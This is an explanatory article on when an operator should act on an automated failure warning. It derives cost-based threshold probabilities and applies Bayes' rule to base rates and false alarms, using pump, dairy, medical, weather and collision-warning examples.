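# When an Operator Should Act on a Failure Warning: Threshold Probabilities and the Calibration of Automated Alerts

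## The decision an operator faces when a warning sounds

An automated warning is a signal that a system gives when its sensor readings suggest that something has gone wrong or soon will. Smoke detectors and cockpit alerts are examples. The simplest systems have only two outputs. They stay silent or show a green light while the readings are within a set range, and sound a tone or light a red lamp when the readings leave it. Sensors are noisy and have technical limits, so no such system is perfectly reliable (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*). These systems miss some failures and give some warnings when nothing is wrong. When a warning sounds, the operator, who usually has final responsibility for safety, has to decide what to do without knowing whether the warning is correct.

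Decision theorists describe a choice like this in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state is a fact outside the decision-maker's control: the equipment is failing or it is normal, and the operator cannot see which. An act is something the operator can do, such as shutting the equipment down or letting it run. Each pairing of an act with a state produces an outcome, so two acts and two states give four outcomes. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, illustrates them with a wartime radar operator on the south coast of Britain, often working alone, who had to judge whether the dots on the screen were enemy aircraft or stray noise before alerting the nearest air base. For an operator watching over equipment, the outcomes are these:

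| | Equipment is failing | Equipment is normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator acts** | Hit: the operator deals with a real failure | False alarm: the operator pays for acting and gains nothing |
| **Operator does not act** | Miss: the failure runs its course | Correct rejection: work goes on as usual |

Researchers use the same four names for the detector's results, based on whether it warns or stays silent instead of what the operator does. The detector's result can differ from the operator's. If the detector warns about healthy equipment and the operator ignores the warning, the detector has produced a false alarm and the operator has made a correct rejection.

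### Describing the detector

Three numbers describe how often failures occur and how well a warning system detects them. The base rate is the probability of failure before anyone takes a warning into account. The hit rate is the share of failures for which the system gives a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal situations in which the system gives a warning.

Both rates are necessary because an alarm that never stops ringing has a hit rate of 100%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces and later has to tell them apart from 25 new ones. Someone who answers "old" every time gets all 25 studied faces right without showing any memory of them. In the worked example, one person correctly calls 21 of the 25 old faces "old" and wrongly calls 4 of the 25 new faces "old", for a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm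 rate of 16%. Another person has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. By the encyclopedia's measure, the two have equally good memories and differ only in how familiar a face must feel before they call it "old".

The designer of a detector has the same freedom in choosing the alarm cutoff, the sensor reading at which the alarm sounds. With a lower cutoff, the alarm catches more failures but also disturbs the operator more often when nothing is wrong.

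The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of warnings that are false, which depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. In the memory test, which has as many new faces as old, both are 16%, since 4 of the 25 "old" answers are wrong. If the test had contained 250 new faces, the same false-alarm rate would have produced 40 false alarms alongside the 21 hits, and about two thirds of the "old" answers would have been wrong, even though the person's memory was no worse.

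Odds are sometimes more convenient than probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of failure is odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1.

### Weighing outcomes

The operator needs to consider both how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, since a small chance of a disaster may deserve more attention than a large chance of a nuisance. Expected value combines the two. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the act with the lowest expected loss when all the outcomes are losses.

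The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so it is better to take it. If the values are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so it is better to leave it. To decide whether to act on a warning, an operator therefore needs to know how much worse a failure is than a needless shutdown, not only that it is worse.

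Psychologists who study motivation use a related idea called expectancy–value, which multiplies how likely a result is by how much it matters. Lumen Learning's *Expectancy x value*, part of an open textbook, explains why the two are multiplied. Students have no motivation to do a task they see no value in, even if they are sure of succeeding, or one they value highly but have no hope of succeeding at. Likewise, an operator has no reason to act on a failure that is certain but harmless, or on one that would be ruinous but cannot happen.

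The psychological theories describe what people choose. In *Motivation, Achievement, and Situated Expectancy–Value Theory*, Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues (2027) trace how culture, family and school shape people's expectations and values, and they treat the two as interacting in complex ways rather than simply multiplying together. Expected-value reasoning about warnings is normative, meaning it concerns what a person ought to choose. People often depart from it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not settle whether they should.

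In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied this decision in the control room of a cheese factory in Israel. An alert there indicates that one of 30 milk containers is empty and ready for cleaning, and the operator can press a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and causes a false alert. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in delayed production if the container is empty.

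The factory gets roughly one false alert for every 3,900 true ones. The operators also have some idea whether a container is empty, because they remember filling it, and they put their chance of being right at 90%. Douer and colleagues calculated that even when the operator believes the container still holds milk, the probability that it is empty after an alert is 99.775%. Going to look then has an expected cost of about 748 shekels (0.99775 × 750), while flushing has an expected cost of about 11 (0.00225 × 5,040), so the operator should press the button despite the doubt.

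These figures cover direct costs only. Ruining a tank of milk also damages the operator's reputation, and inspecting one takes effort and leaves the control room one person short. But the loss from a wrong flush would have to be more than sixty times larger for inspecting first to be cheaper, so the conclusion does not depend on a precise estimate.

### Where the analysis comes from

The basic tools come from signal detection theory, the study of how an observer or a device separates a signal from noise. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, date the theory to the 1940s, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates its modern form to the early 1950s and traces its roots to Gustav Fechner's work on perception in 1860. The theory treats a detector as comparing a noisy measurement with a cutoff, and it shows how the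 best cutoff depends on the base rate and the values of the four outcomes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used similar expected-value reasoning to ask whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, asked how a person who receives a warning should best respond, using the example of a simplified cockpit system that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine.

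Meyer also distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is refraining from action while it is silent. Meyer had raised this as a possible distinction three years earlier, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). The distinction is useful because an operator can show one without the other. A pilot might respond to every ice warning but still check for ice every few minutes when no warning has sounded, which is high compliance with low reliance. Another might trust the silence completely and dismiss most warnings. An operator deciding whether to comply needs to know how often warnings are true, and one deciding whether to rely on silence needs to know how often it can be trusted.

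Each way of depending on the system leads to a different kind of error. An operator makes an omission error by not acting on a real failure, typically because the automation gave no warning, and a commission error by acting on a false warning. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that imperfect decision aids lead people to make both kinds of error.

Authors define commission errors differently. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines them more narrowly, as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The fault under this definition is neglecting evidence. In a simulated flight task, however, Skitka counted a commission error whenever a participant followed a false directive. Both definitions give the same count in that experiment, because participants also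 had gauges and a map that they knew were always accurate, so anyone who followed a false directive was neglecting better evidence. The definitions give different results when the operator has nothing else to consult. A person who evacuates a building because a remote smoke detector has gone off, and then learns that there was no fire, has made a commission error under the broader definition but has not neglected any available evidence.

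Manzey and colleagues describe three options for an operator who can check a warning against other data: comply with the alarm, ignore it, or check it before deciding. Checking takes time away from other work, as it does in the dairy. An operator without access to other data has only the first two options, and the decision depends on how likely the warning is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

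### The plant pump

In this invented example, a pump in a plant may be about to fail. The operator can stop it, which prevents the failure but costs 10 units in lost production. If the operator lets it run and it fails, the damage costs 200 units. The units could be thousands of dollars or hours of lost output, because multiplying every cost by the same amount does not change which choice is better.

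| | Pump is about to fail | Pump is normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator stops the pump** | 10 | 10 |
| **Operator lets it run** | 200 | 0 |

The base rate of failure is 0.2% per shift, or one shift in 500, which is odds of 1 to 499. With no other information, letting the pump run has an expected cost of 0.002 × 200 = 0.4 units per shift, and stopping it costs 10. Stopping the pump every shift as a precaution would therefore cost 25 times the expected loss it avoided.

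The plant's warning system sounds before 90% of real failures (its hit rate) and during 5% of normal shifts (its false-alarm rate). When it sounds, the operator has no second gauge to check and no time to open the pump and look, so the only choices are to stop the pump or let it run.

The answer depends on two probabilities. The first is the threshold probability of failure, above which stopping the pump is the better choice. The costs in the table determine this threshold. The second is the probability of failure once the warning has sounded. We can calculate it from the base rate and the two error rates using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

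A warning sounds partway through a shift, and the operator must decide whether to stop the pump. The system catches most failures, and a failure costs twenty times as much as a stop. But failures are rare, and the alarm also sounds in some shifts when the pump is working properly.

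## How costs and benefits fix the threshold probability

Whether the operator should stop the pump depends on the probability p that it will fail. Stopping costs 10 units whether or not the pump would have failed, and letting it run has an expected cost of 200p. If p is 2%, running has an expected cost of 4 units and is the better choice. If p is 20%, the expected cost of running is 40 units, so stopping is better. The two choices are equally good when 200p = 10, which gives p = 10/200 = 5%. This is the pump's threshold probability, written p*. The operator should stop the pump if p is above 5% and let it run if p is below that.

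### The general formula

The pump is a simple case, because a stop costs the same in both states and running a healthy pump costs nothing. In general the four outcomes can have four different costs:

- a is the cost of acting when the failure is real
- b is the cost of acting when the equipment is normal
- c is the cost of not acting when the failure is real
- d is the cost of not acting when the equipment is normal

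Acting has an expected cost of pa + (1 − p)b, and not acting has an expected cost of pc + (1 − p)d. At the threshold the two are equal:

pa + (1 − p)b = pc + (1 − p)d

Collecting the terms for normal equipment on the left and those for a real failure on the right gives:

(1 − p)(b − d) = p(c − a)

The difference b − d is the cost of acting needlessly, which we can call H for harm. The difference c − a is the net benefit of acting when the failure is real, or B. It equals the loss that acting avoids minus what acting costs. Substituting these and solving for p:

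(1 − p)H = pB

H = p(H + B)

p* = H / (H + B)

For the pump, H is 10 − 0 = 10 and B is 200 − 10 = 190, so p* is 10/200 = 5%, as before.

If acting always prevents the loss and costs the same amount C whether or not a failure is coming, then H = C and B = L − C, where L is the loss from an unprevented failure. H and B add up to L, so the formula reduces to p* = C/L.

The formula assumes that H and B are both positive, because if either were zero, the probability of failure would not matter. If acting needlessly did no harm, the operator could act every time, and if acting on a real failure brought no benefit, the operator would never have a reason to act.

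The threshold can also be written as odds, p*/(1 − p*), which equal H/B. For the pump, the odds are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. At the threshold, the plant makes 19 needless stops for each failure it prevents, and those stops cost 190 units, the same amount it saves by preventing the failure. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains medical thresholds in the same way, noting that a doctor who treats at a 10% risk of disease is willing to treat nine healthy patients for each sick one.

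| Cost of a stop | Cost of a failure | Threshold probability | Needless stops worth accepting per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 9 |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 19 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 99 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 999 |

The two rows at 5% have the same threshold because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that adding the same amount to the cost of all four outcomes also leaves the threshold unchanged. The operator's wages for the shift, for example, are due whatever happens to the pump, so they don't affect the decision.

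A common mistake is to enter a cost of zero for every correct decision. Stopping a pump that was about to fail is correct, but it still costs 10 units. Entering zero there gives B = 200 instead of 190, and a threshold of 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 5%. The error is small here, but it grows as the cost of acting approaches the loss. If a failure cost only 12 units, the right threshold would be 10/12, or 83%, and the mistaken one would be 10/22, or 45%. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline, such as the decision-maker's position before the choice.

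### The same rule in three fields

Meteorology had this rule before the other two fields that use it. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) reports that Ångström's papers of 1919 and 1922 already described users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value they risk without it. Meteorologists now call this the cost-loss model. Its rule is to protect against bad weather when the probability exceeds this ratio, C/L.

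Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost-loss ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions. They are 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin producer should therefore protect the crop when the chance of damaging weather reaches 3%, even though about 97 times in 100 the weather will then be fine.

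*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's fable, in which villagers run to help a shepherd boy, find no wolf, and stop coming after two or three such alarms. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour of work worth $10, so responding costs $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The threshold is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should call for help even if he thinks there is only a 10% chance of a wolf.

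If he did so, and his estimates were sound, as many as 90% of his warnings could be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two thirds had been false. If the remaining third had been true, ignoring a call would have had an expected cost of $200 (a third of $600), compared with $60 for answering it. The estimate is rough, and a wolf that took only one sheep would raise the threshold to 30%, but even then the villagers would have done better to keep responding. The boy in the fable was lying, so his calls were not evidence of wolves. Roulston and Smith's argument applies to an honest boy who is often wrong, and they then model how false alarms reduce people's willingness to respond.

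In medicine, the state is whether the patient has a disease and the act is treatment. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived a treatment threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives as 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off treatment leaves a healthy one. This is equal to H/(H + B). In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the analysis to doctors who can order a test before deciding.

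Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula gives the wrong answer if the same uncertainty enters both the probability and the loss. Suppose that a cracked seal makes the pump fail half the time. Running the pump with a cracked seal then has an expected cost of 100 units, so the operator should stop it if the probability of a crack is above 10/100, or 10%. But the threshold for the probability of failure is still 5%. An operator who compares the probability of failure with the 10% threshold counts the one-in-two chance twice, and will wrongly let the pump run when the probability of failure is between 5% and 10%.

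Computer scientists use the rule for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 payment, H is 20 + 20 = $40 and B is 1,000 + 20 = $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds 40/1,060, or 3.8%. The bank should therefore refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%.

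Deciding by whichever state is more likely means using a 50% threshold, which is right only when H and B are equal. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that judging a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, also assumes that H and B are equal. In its survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Designers of collision alarms for cars, by contrast, usually regard a missed collision as much worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times worse, the formula in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

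### When costs are hard to state

The threshold probability is a guess if the costs used to calculate it are guesses. A plant manager may know the price of a new pump but not the cost of disappointing a customer, and may be unwilling to put any price on an injury.

The operator only needs to know whether the probability of failure is above or below the threshold, so rough cost estimates can be enough. Suppose the manager is sure only that a stop costs between 5 and 20 units and a failure between 100 and 400. The lowest possible threshold is 5/400, or 1.25%, and the highest is 20/100, or 20%. The operator should let the pump run if the probability of failure is below 1.25% and stop it if the probability is above 20%, and needs better cost estimates only if the probability is between the two.

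The manager can also calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. At the base rate of 0.2%, with a stop costing 10 units, stopping the pump without a warning makes sense only if a failure would cost more than 5,000 units. A manager who cannot say whether a failure costs 150 or 300 units may still be certain that it costs less than 5,000.

Medical researchers take a similar approach in decision curve analysis, which plots the benefit of using a prediction model against the threshold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies it to thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as bad. Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's performance over a plausible range like this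 one. An average over every threshold from 0 to 100% would give weight to ratios that no doctor would accept.

Another approach is to ask people for their threshold and work out from it how bad they consider a missed problem relative to an unnecessary action. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His answer implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and he doesn't have to assign a value to either one.

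But stated thresholds can be very different from calculated ones. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda who put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5%. Their own estimates of the harms of the disease and the treatment implied a threshold of 2.8%. The stated threshold is right only if treating someone without the disease does slightly more harm than treating someone with it does good, which is hard to believe when the disease is often fatal. Either the professionals misjudged the threshold or the calculation left out something they cared about, such as the strain on clinics. Asking for both figures at least reveals the disagreement.

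### Whose costs count

The pump's 5% threshold is based on the plant's losses, but the operator's losses may differ. Suppose a reprimand for a needless stop is as bad for the operator as losing 3 units, and blame for a failure is as bad as losing 12. If the operator loses nothing by stopping a pump that would have failed or running one that doesn't fail, the operator's personal threshold is 3/(3 + 12), or 20%. When the probability of failure is between 5% and 20%, the operator is better off letting the pump run, even though stopping it would be better for the plant. If the plant instead never questioned a stop and fired anyone who let a pump fail, the operator would have reason to stop the pump even when failure was very unlikely.

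The formula works with either party's costs but does not determine whose should count. If the aim is to protect the plant, its managers can set the threshold and make sure that operators who follow it do not suffer for it.

The tuberculosis research suggests that personal costs can move a threshold in either direction. In the Rwandan study, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. In a similar study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the threshold fell from 2.9% to 2.0%.

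People can also do worse by relying on a decision rule that suits someone else's costs. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have given them, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. A much wider range of users benefited when the centre gave probabilities instead, because each user could then apply their own threshold.

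### Very large losses

As the loss grows, the threshold approaches zero. If a pump failure could release a toxic gas and cost a million units, a 10-unit stop would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100,000. That is far below the base rate of 1 in 500, so the operator would have to stop the pump every shift, whether or not the alarm sounded. Critics may argue that the rule fails here, since almost any activity has some tiny chance of causing a disaster.

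If the figures are right, the conclusion about the pump is sensible, because nobody should run a pump that has a 1 in 500 chance each shift of causing such a disaster. The plant should replace it. Doctors also accept thresholds near zero in some emergencies. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in South Africa that presented clinicians with hypothetical patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis. The clinicians' choices implied a threshold of about 0% for unstable patients who might have tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain, and about 80% for stable hospital patients who might have tuberculosis elsewhere in the body.

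Acting to prevent a disaster often has a high cost too. The cost of evacuating a town includes the disruption to thousands of lives and possible injuries. If an evacuation costs 50,000 units and prevents a loss of a million, the threshold is 5%, the same as for the pump. Some precautions could themselves cause a disaster, and that risk raises the threshold further.

More seriously, the rule becomes very sensitive to errors in the probability. Motro and colleagues show that a misjudged probability raises the expected cost by at most the size of the error times the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm. For the pump, those costs are 190 and 10, so an error of one percentage point adds at most 2 units. With a loss of a million units, the same error could add up to 10,000. An operator who cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million cannot tell whether the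 pump is above or below a threshold of 1 in 100,000. The formula is still correct, but the operator may have no estimate accurate enough to use in it.

### Risk aversion and worst-case rules

A certain loss of 10 units has the same expected cost as a 5% chance of losing 200. Choosing by expected cost is reasonable for a company that faces many such choices and can absorb an occasional large loss, because doing so will give it the lowest average cost. A small firm that a single failure would bankrupt may prefer the certain loss.

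An alternative rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but this rule does not use probabilities. The worst outcome of stopping the pump is a loss of 10 units, and the worst outcome of running it is a loss of 200. An operator who followed the rule would therefore stop the pump every shift, however unlikely a failure was, and a warning would make no difference.

Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, describes a milder version for businesses with limited capital, in which they protect themselves more often than under the cost-loss rule but still use the forecast. For 36-hour rain forecasts in Seattle, a business with a cost-loss ratio of 0.40 would protect itself at a forecast probability of 25% instead of 40%. Over 915 forecasts, it would do so 411 times instead of 286, and would be unprotected when it rained 79 times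 instead of 122. By these counts, its total cost would be only about 3% higher, and it would avoid 43 losses that might have come close together.

Expected-value reasoning can also account for risk aversion directly, by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the decision-maker. Richardson shows that the threshold formula keeps the same form, with differences in utility in place of differences in cost. Suppose a firm has 250 units of capital and its utility is the logarithm of what it has left, so that each halving of its capital is equally bad. Stopping the pump leaves 240 units and a failure leaves 50. The threshold is then log(250/240) divided by log(250/50), or about 2.5%, half the original 5%. For a firm with 2,500 units it is 4.8%, so this kind of risk aversion hardly changes the threshold for a company with large reserves.

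*Rational decision making in medicine* defends this approach by arguing that no other known theory of choice meets all the axioms, or basic mathematical conditions, of rational choice. This argument favours the approach over worst-case rules only for people who accept those axioms. It also supports maximising expected utility, not expected money, so it does not require a small firm to use the 5% threshold.

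Risk aversion can favour acting or not acting, depending on what is uncertain. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, explain that it makes treatment more attractive when the doctor is unsure whether the patient is ill, because treatment narrows the gap between the possible outcomes. When the illness is certain but the treatment might fail, treatment widens that gap, so a risk-averse doctor is less inclined to treat. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, strengthens both effects. Stopping the pump costs 10 units whatever its condition, so a cautious operator who is unsure of the probability of failure has reason to stop it when the estimated probability is somewhat below 5%.

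## How a warning changes the probability of failure

The pump's threshold probability is 5%, and before any warning the probability of failure is 0.2% per shift. In a typical run of 100,000 shifts, the pump is about to fail in 200, and the system, which has a hit rate of 90%, warns of 180 of these failures. The pump is normal in the other 99,800 shifts, but a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 4,990 warnings. Of the 5,170 warnings the operator hears, 180, or 3.5%, are true.

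The warning makes failure about 17 times as likely, but the probability is still only 3.5%, which is below the threshold. Letting the pump run after a warning has an expected cost of about 7 units (0.035 × 200), while stopping it costs 10. The operator should therefore let it run, even though the system catches nine failures out of ten.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The 3.5% is the positive predictive value (PPV) of the warning, the share of warnings that are true. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without the imaginary shifts. The probability that the pump is failing, given a warning, is the base rate times the hit rate, divided by the overall probability of a warning. The probability that the pump is normal, given a warning, is the probability that it was normal to begin with times the false-alarm rate, divided by the same overall probability. Dividing the first expression by the second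 cancels the overall probability and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the system warns when the pump is failing than when it is normal. Here it is 0.9/0.05 = 18. The prior odds are 1 to 499, so the posterior odds are 18 to 499, and the probability of failure is 18/(18 + 499), or 3.5%.

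This form of the rule separates the quality of the detector from the rarity of the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people can disagree about how probable a hypothesis is and still agree on how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose the operator thinks this pump is worn and fails once in 250 shifts. The operator and the manager can both accept a likelihood ratio of 18, but the operator's posterior is 18/(18 + 249), or 6.7%, which is enough to justify a stop. They only need to settle the condition of the pump.

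### How good a warning has to be

Acting on a warning pays if the posterior odds are above the threshold odds. The warning therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least:

required likelihood ratio = threshold odds / prior odds

The pump's threshold odds are 1 to 19 and its prior odds are 1 to 499, so the hit rate must be at least 499/19, or about 26.3, times the false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.9/26.3, or about 3.4%.

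| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of failure after a warning | False warnings per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 3.4% | 26 | 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 45 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1% | 90 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 64% | 0.6 |

The last column shows the number of needless stops for each failure prevented. Stopping on a warning is worthwhile if that number is below 19. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is 28, which is too many. At 2%, it is 11, so stopping is worthwhile even though more than nine in ten warnings are still false.

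Improving the hit rate would help less. If the system caught every failure but kept its 5% false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 18 to 20. A system that caught just 60% of failures but had a false-alarm rate of 2% would have a ratio of 30, and its warnings would be worth acting on.

While the ratio is below 26, the operator should let the pump run whether or not the alarm sounds. The alarm could still justify a cheaper response. If slowing the pump for the rest of the shift prevented the failure at a cost of 5 units, the threshold would be 2.5%, and a 3.5% chance of failure would exceed it.

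### Rare failures and mostly false alarms

Even detectors much better than the pump's ordinary alarm have the same problem when the event is rare enough. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) analysed devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. They concluded that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate can give mostly false warnings, because so few traffic situations lead to a collision.

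Parasuraman and Hancock work through a numerical example in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Their detector has a hit rate of 99.23% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 198. If one situation in 1,000 is an impending collision, one warning in 6 is true, but if the rate is one in 10,000, only one warning in 50 is true. Lowering the alarm cutoff to catch 99.9% of collisions would also produce many more false alarms, and only one warning in 286 would then be true.

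They took a realistic base rate from a simulation based on 35,689 pairs of vehicles, whose speeds and spacing came from sensors in a highway in Albuquerque. The simulation estimated 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. At that rate, about one warning in 30 from the example detector would be true. Even if a detector had a hit rate of 99.99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, only about two in three of its warnings would be true. The base rate is uncertain because, as Parasuraman and Hancock acknowledge, drivers usually brake in time, so the data do not show how often they would have crashed if they had done nothing. If they would have crashed more than 173 times per million stops, a larger share of the warnings would be true.

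A warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a driver should respond when the probability of a collision is above about 9%. That means responding to a warning that is true one time in 6 (17%) but not to one that is true one time in 50 (2%). Parasuraman and Hancock wanted a PPV above 50% because people would otherwise stop paying attention, not because responding would do more harm than good.

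Computer security has even lower base rates. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught both, it would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be true. The hit rate matters much less. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%. The "base-rate fallacy" means judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how common the condition is.

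The base rate can also be high, and then even a poor detector gives mostly true warnings. For a laboratory simulation of a chemical plant, Manzey and colleagues used an alarm with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Its likelihood ratio is only 2. They left the alarm as it was and changed only how often the product was faulty:

| Base rate of faults | Probability of a fault after an alarm (PPV) | Probability of a fault after silence |
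|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2% |
| 18% | 30% | 7% |
| 33% | 50% | 14% |
| 54% | 70% | 28% |
| 81% | 90% | 59% |

An operator might think this alarm excellent after using it only in the last condition, or broken after using it only in the first, even though the alarm is the same in both.

Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, objected to an intrusion detector that reported "Certainty: 60". The designer meant that 60% of such alarms would be real attacks, but a designer cannot know that without knowing where the detector will be installed. Szolovits gives the example of a detector with a likelihood ratio of 100, which means that an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. On a student's dial-up connection, where the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. On a university IT worker's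 computer, just after student hackers have threatened to bring the system down, the odds before the alarm might be 1 to 2, and the same alarm has a 98% chance of being real.

A likelihood ratio measured in one setting applies in another only if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. A vibration alarm that the maker tested on new pumps may sound more often on healthy old ones, which shake more. Its false-alarm rate would then be higher than the maker measured, and its likelihood ratio lower.

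### What silence means

The absence of a warning also changes the probability of failure. Its likelihood ratio is the share of failures the system misses divided by the share of normal situations in which it stays silent. For the pump this is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so silence cuts the odds of failure to roughly a tenth of their previous value. The probability falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700.

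If a warning raises the probability of failure, the absence of a warning must lower it. This follows from a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mixing: the probability before the evidence is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how often each result occurs. The pump's alarm sounds in 5.17% of shifts, and the probability of failure in those shifts is 3.5%. In the other 94.83%, the alarm stays silent and the probability is 0.021%. The weighted average is 0.2%, the base rate. An operator who becomes more worried when the alarm sounds but no less worried when it stays silent is therefore inconsistent.

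As the base rate of faults rises, the PPV increases, but an operator can place less trust in silence. In the last row of Manzey and colleagues' conditions, silence lowers the probability of a fault from 81% to 59%, so the product is still more likely to be faulty than not.

When failures are very rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always right, but mostly because there are so few failures to miss. On Axelsson's network, someone who unplugged the detector and assumed that every event was harmless would be right 99.998% of the time. A better measure of how useful the absence of an alarm is would be how much it reduces the risk. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical air-cargo scanner with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the pump's alarm. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a threat. The scanner passes 9,510 items without an alarm, including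 10 that contain a threat and would still go onto aircraft. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the risk that an item contains a threat from 1 in 101 to 1 in 951.

### Combining a warning with other evidence

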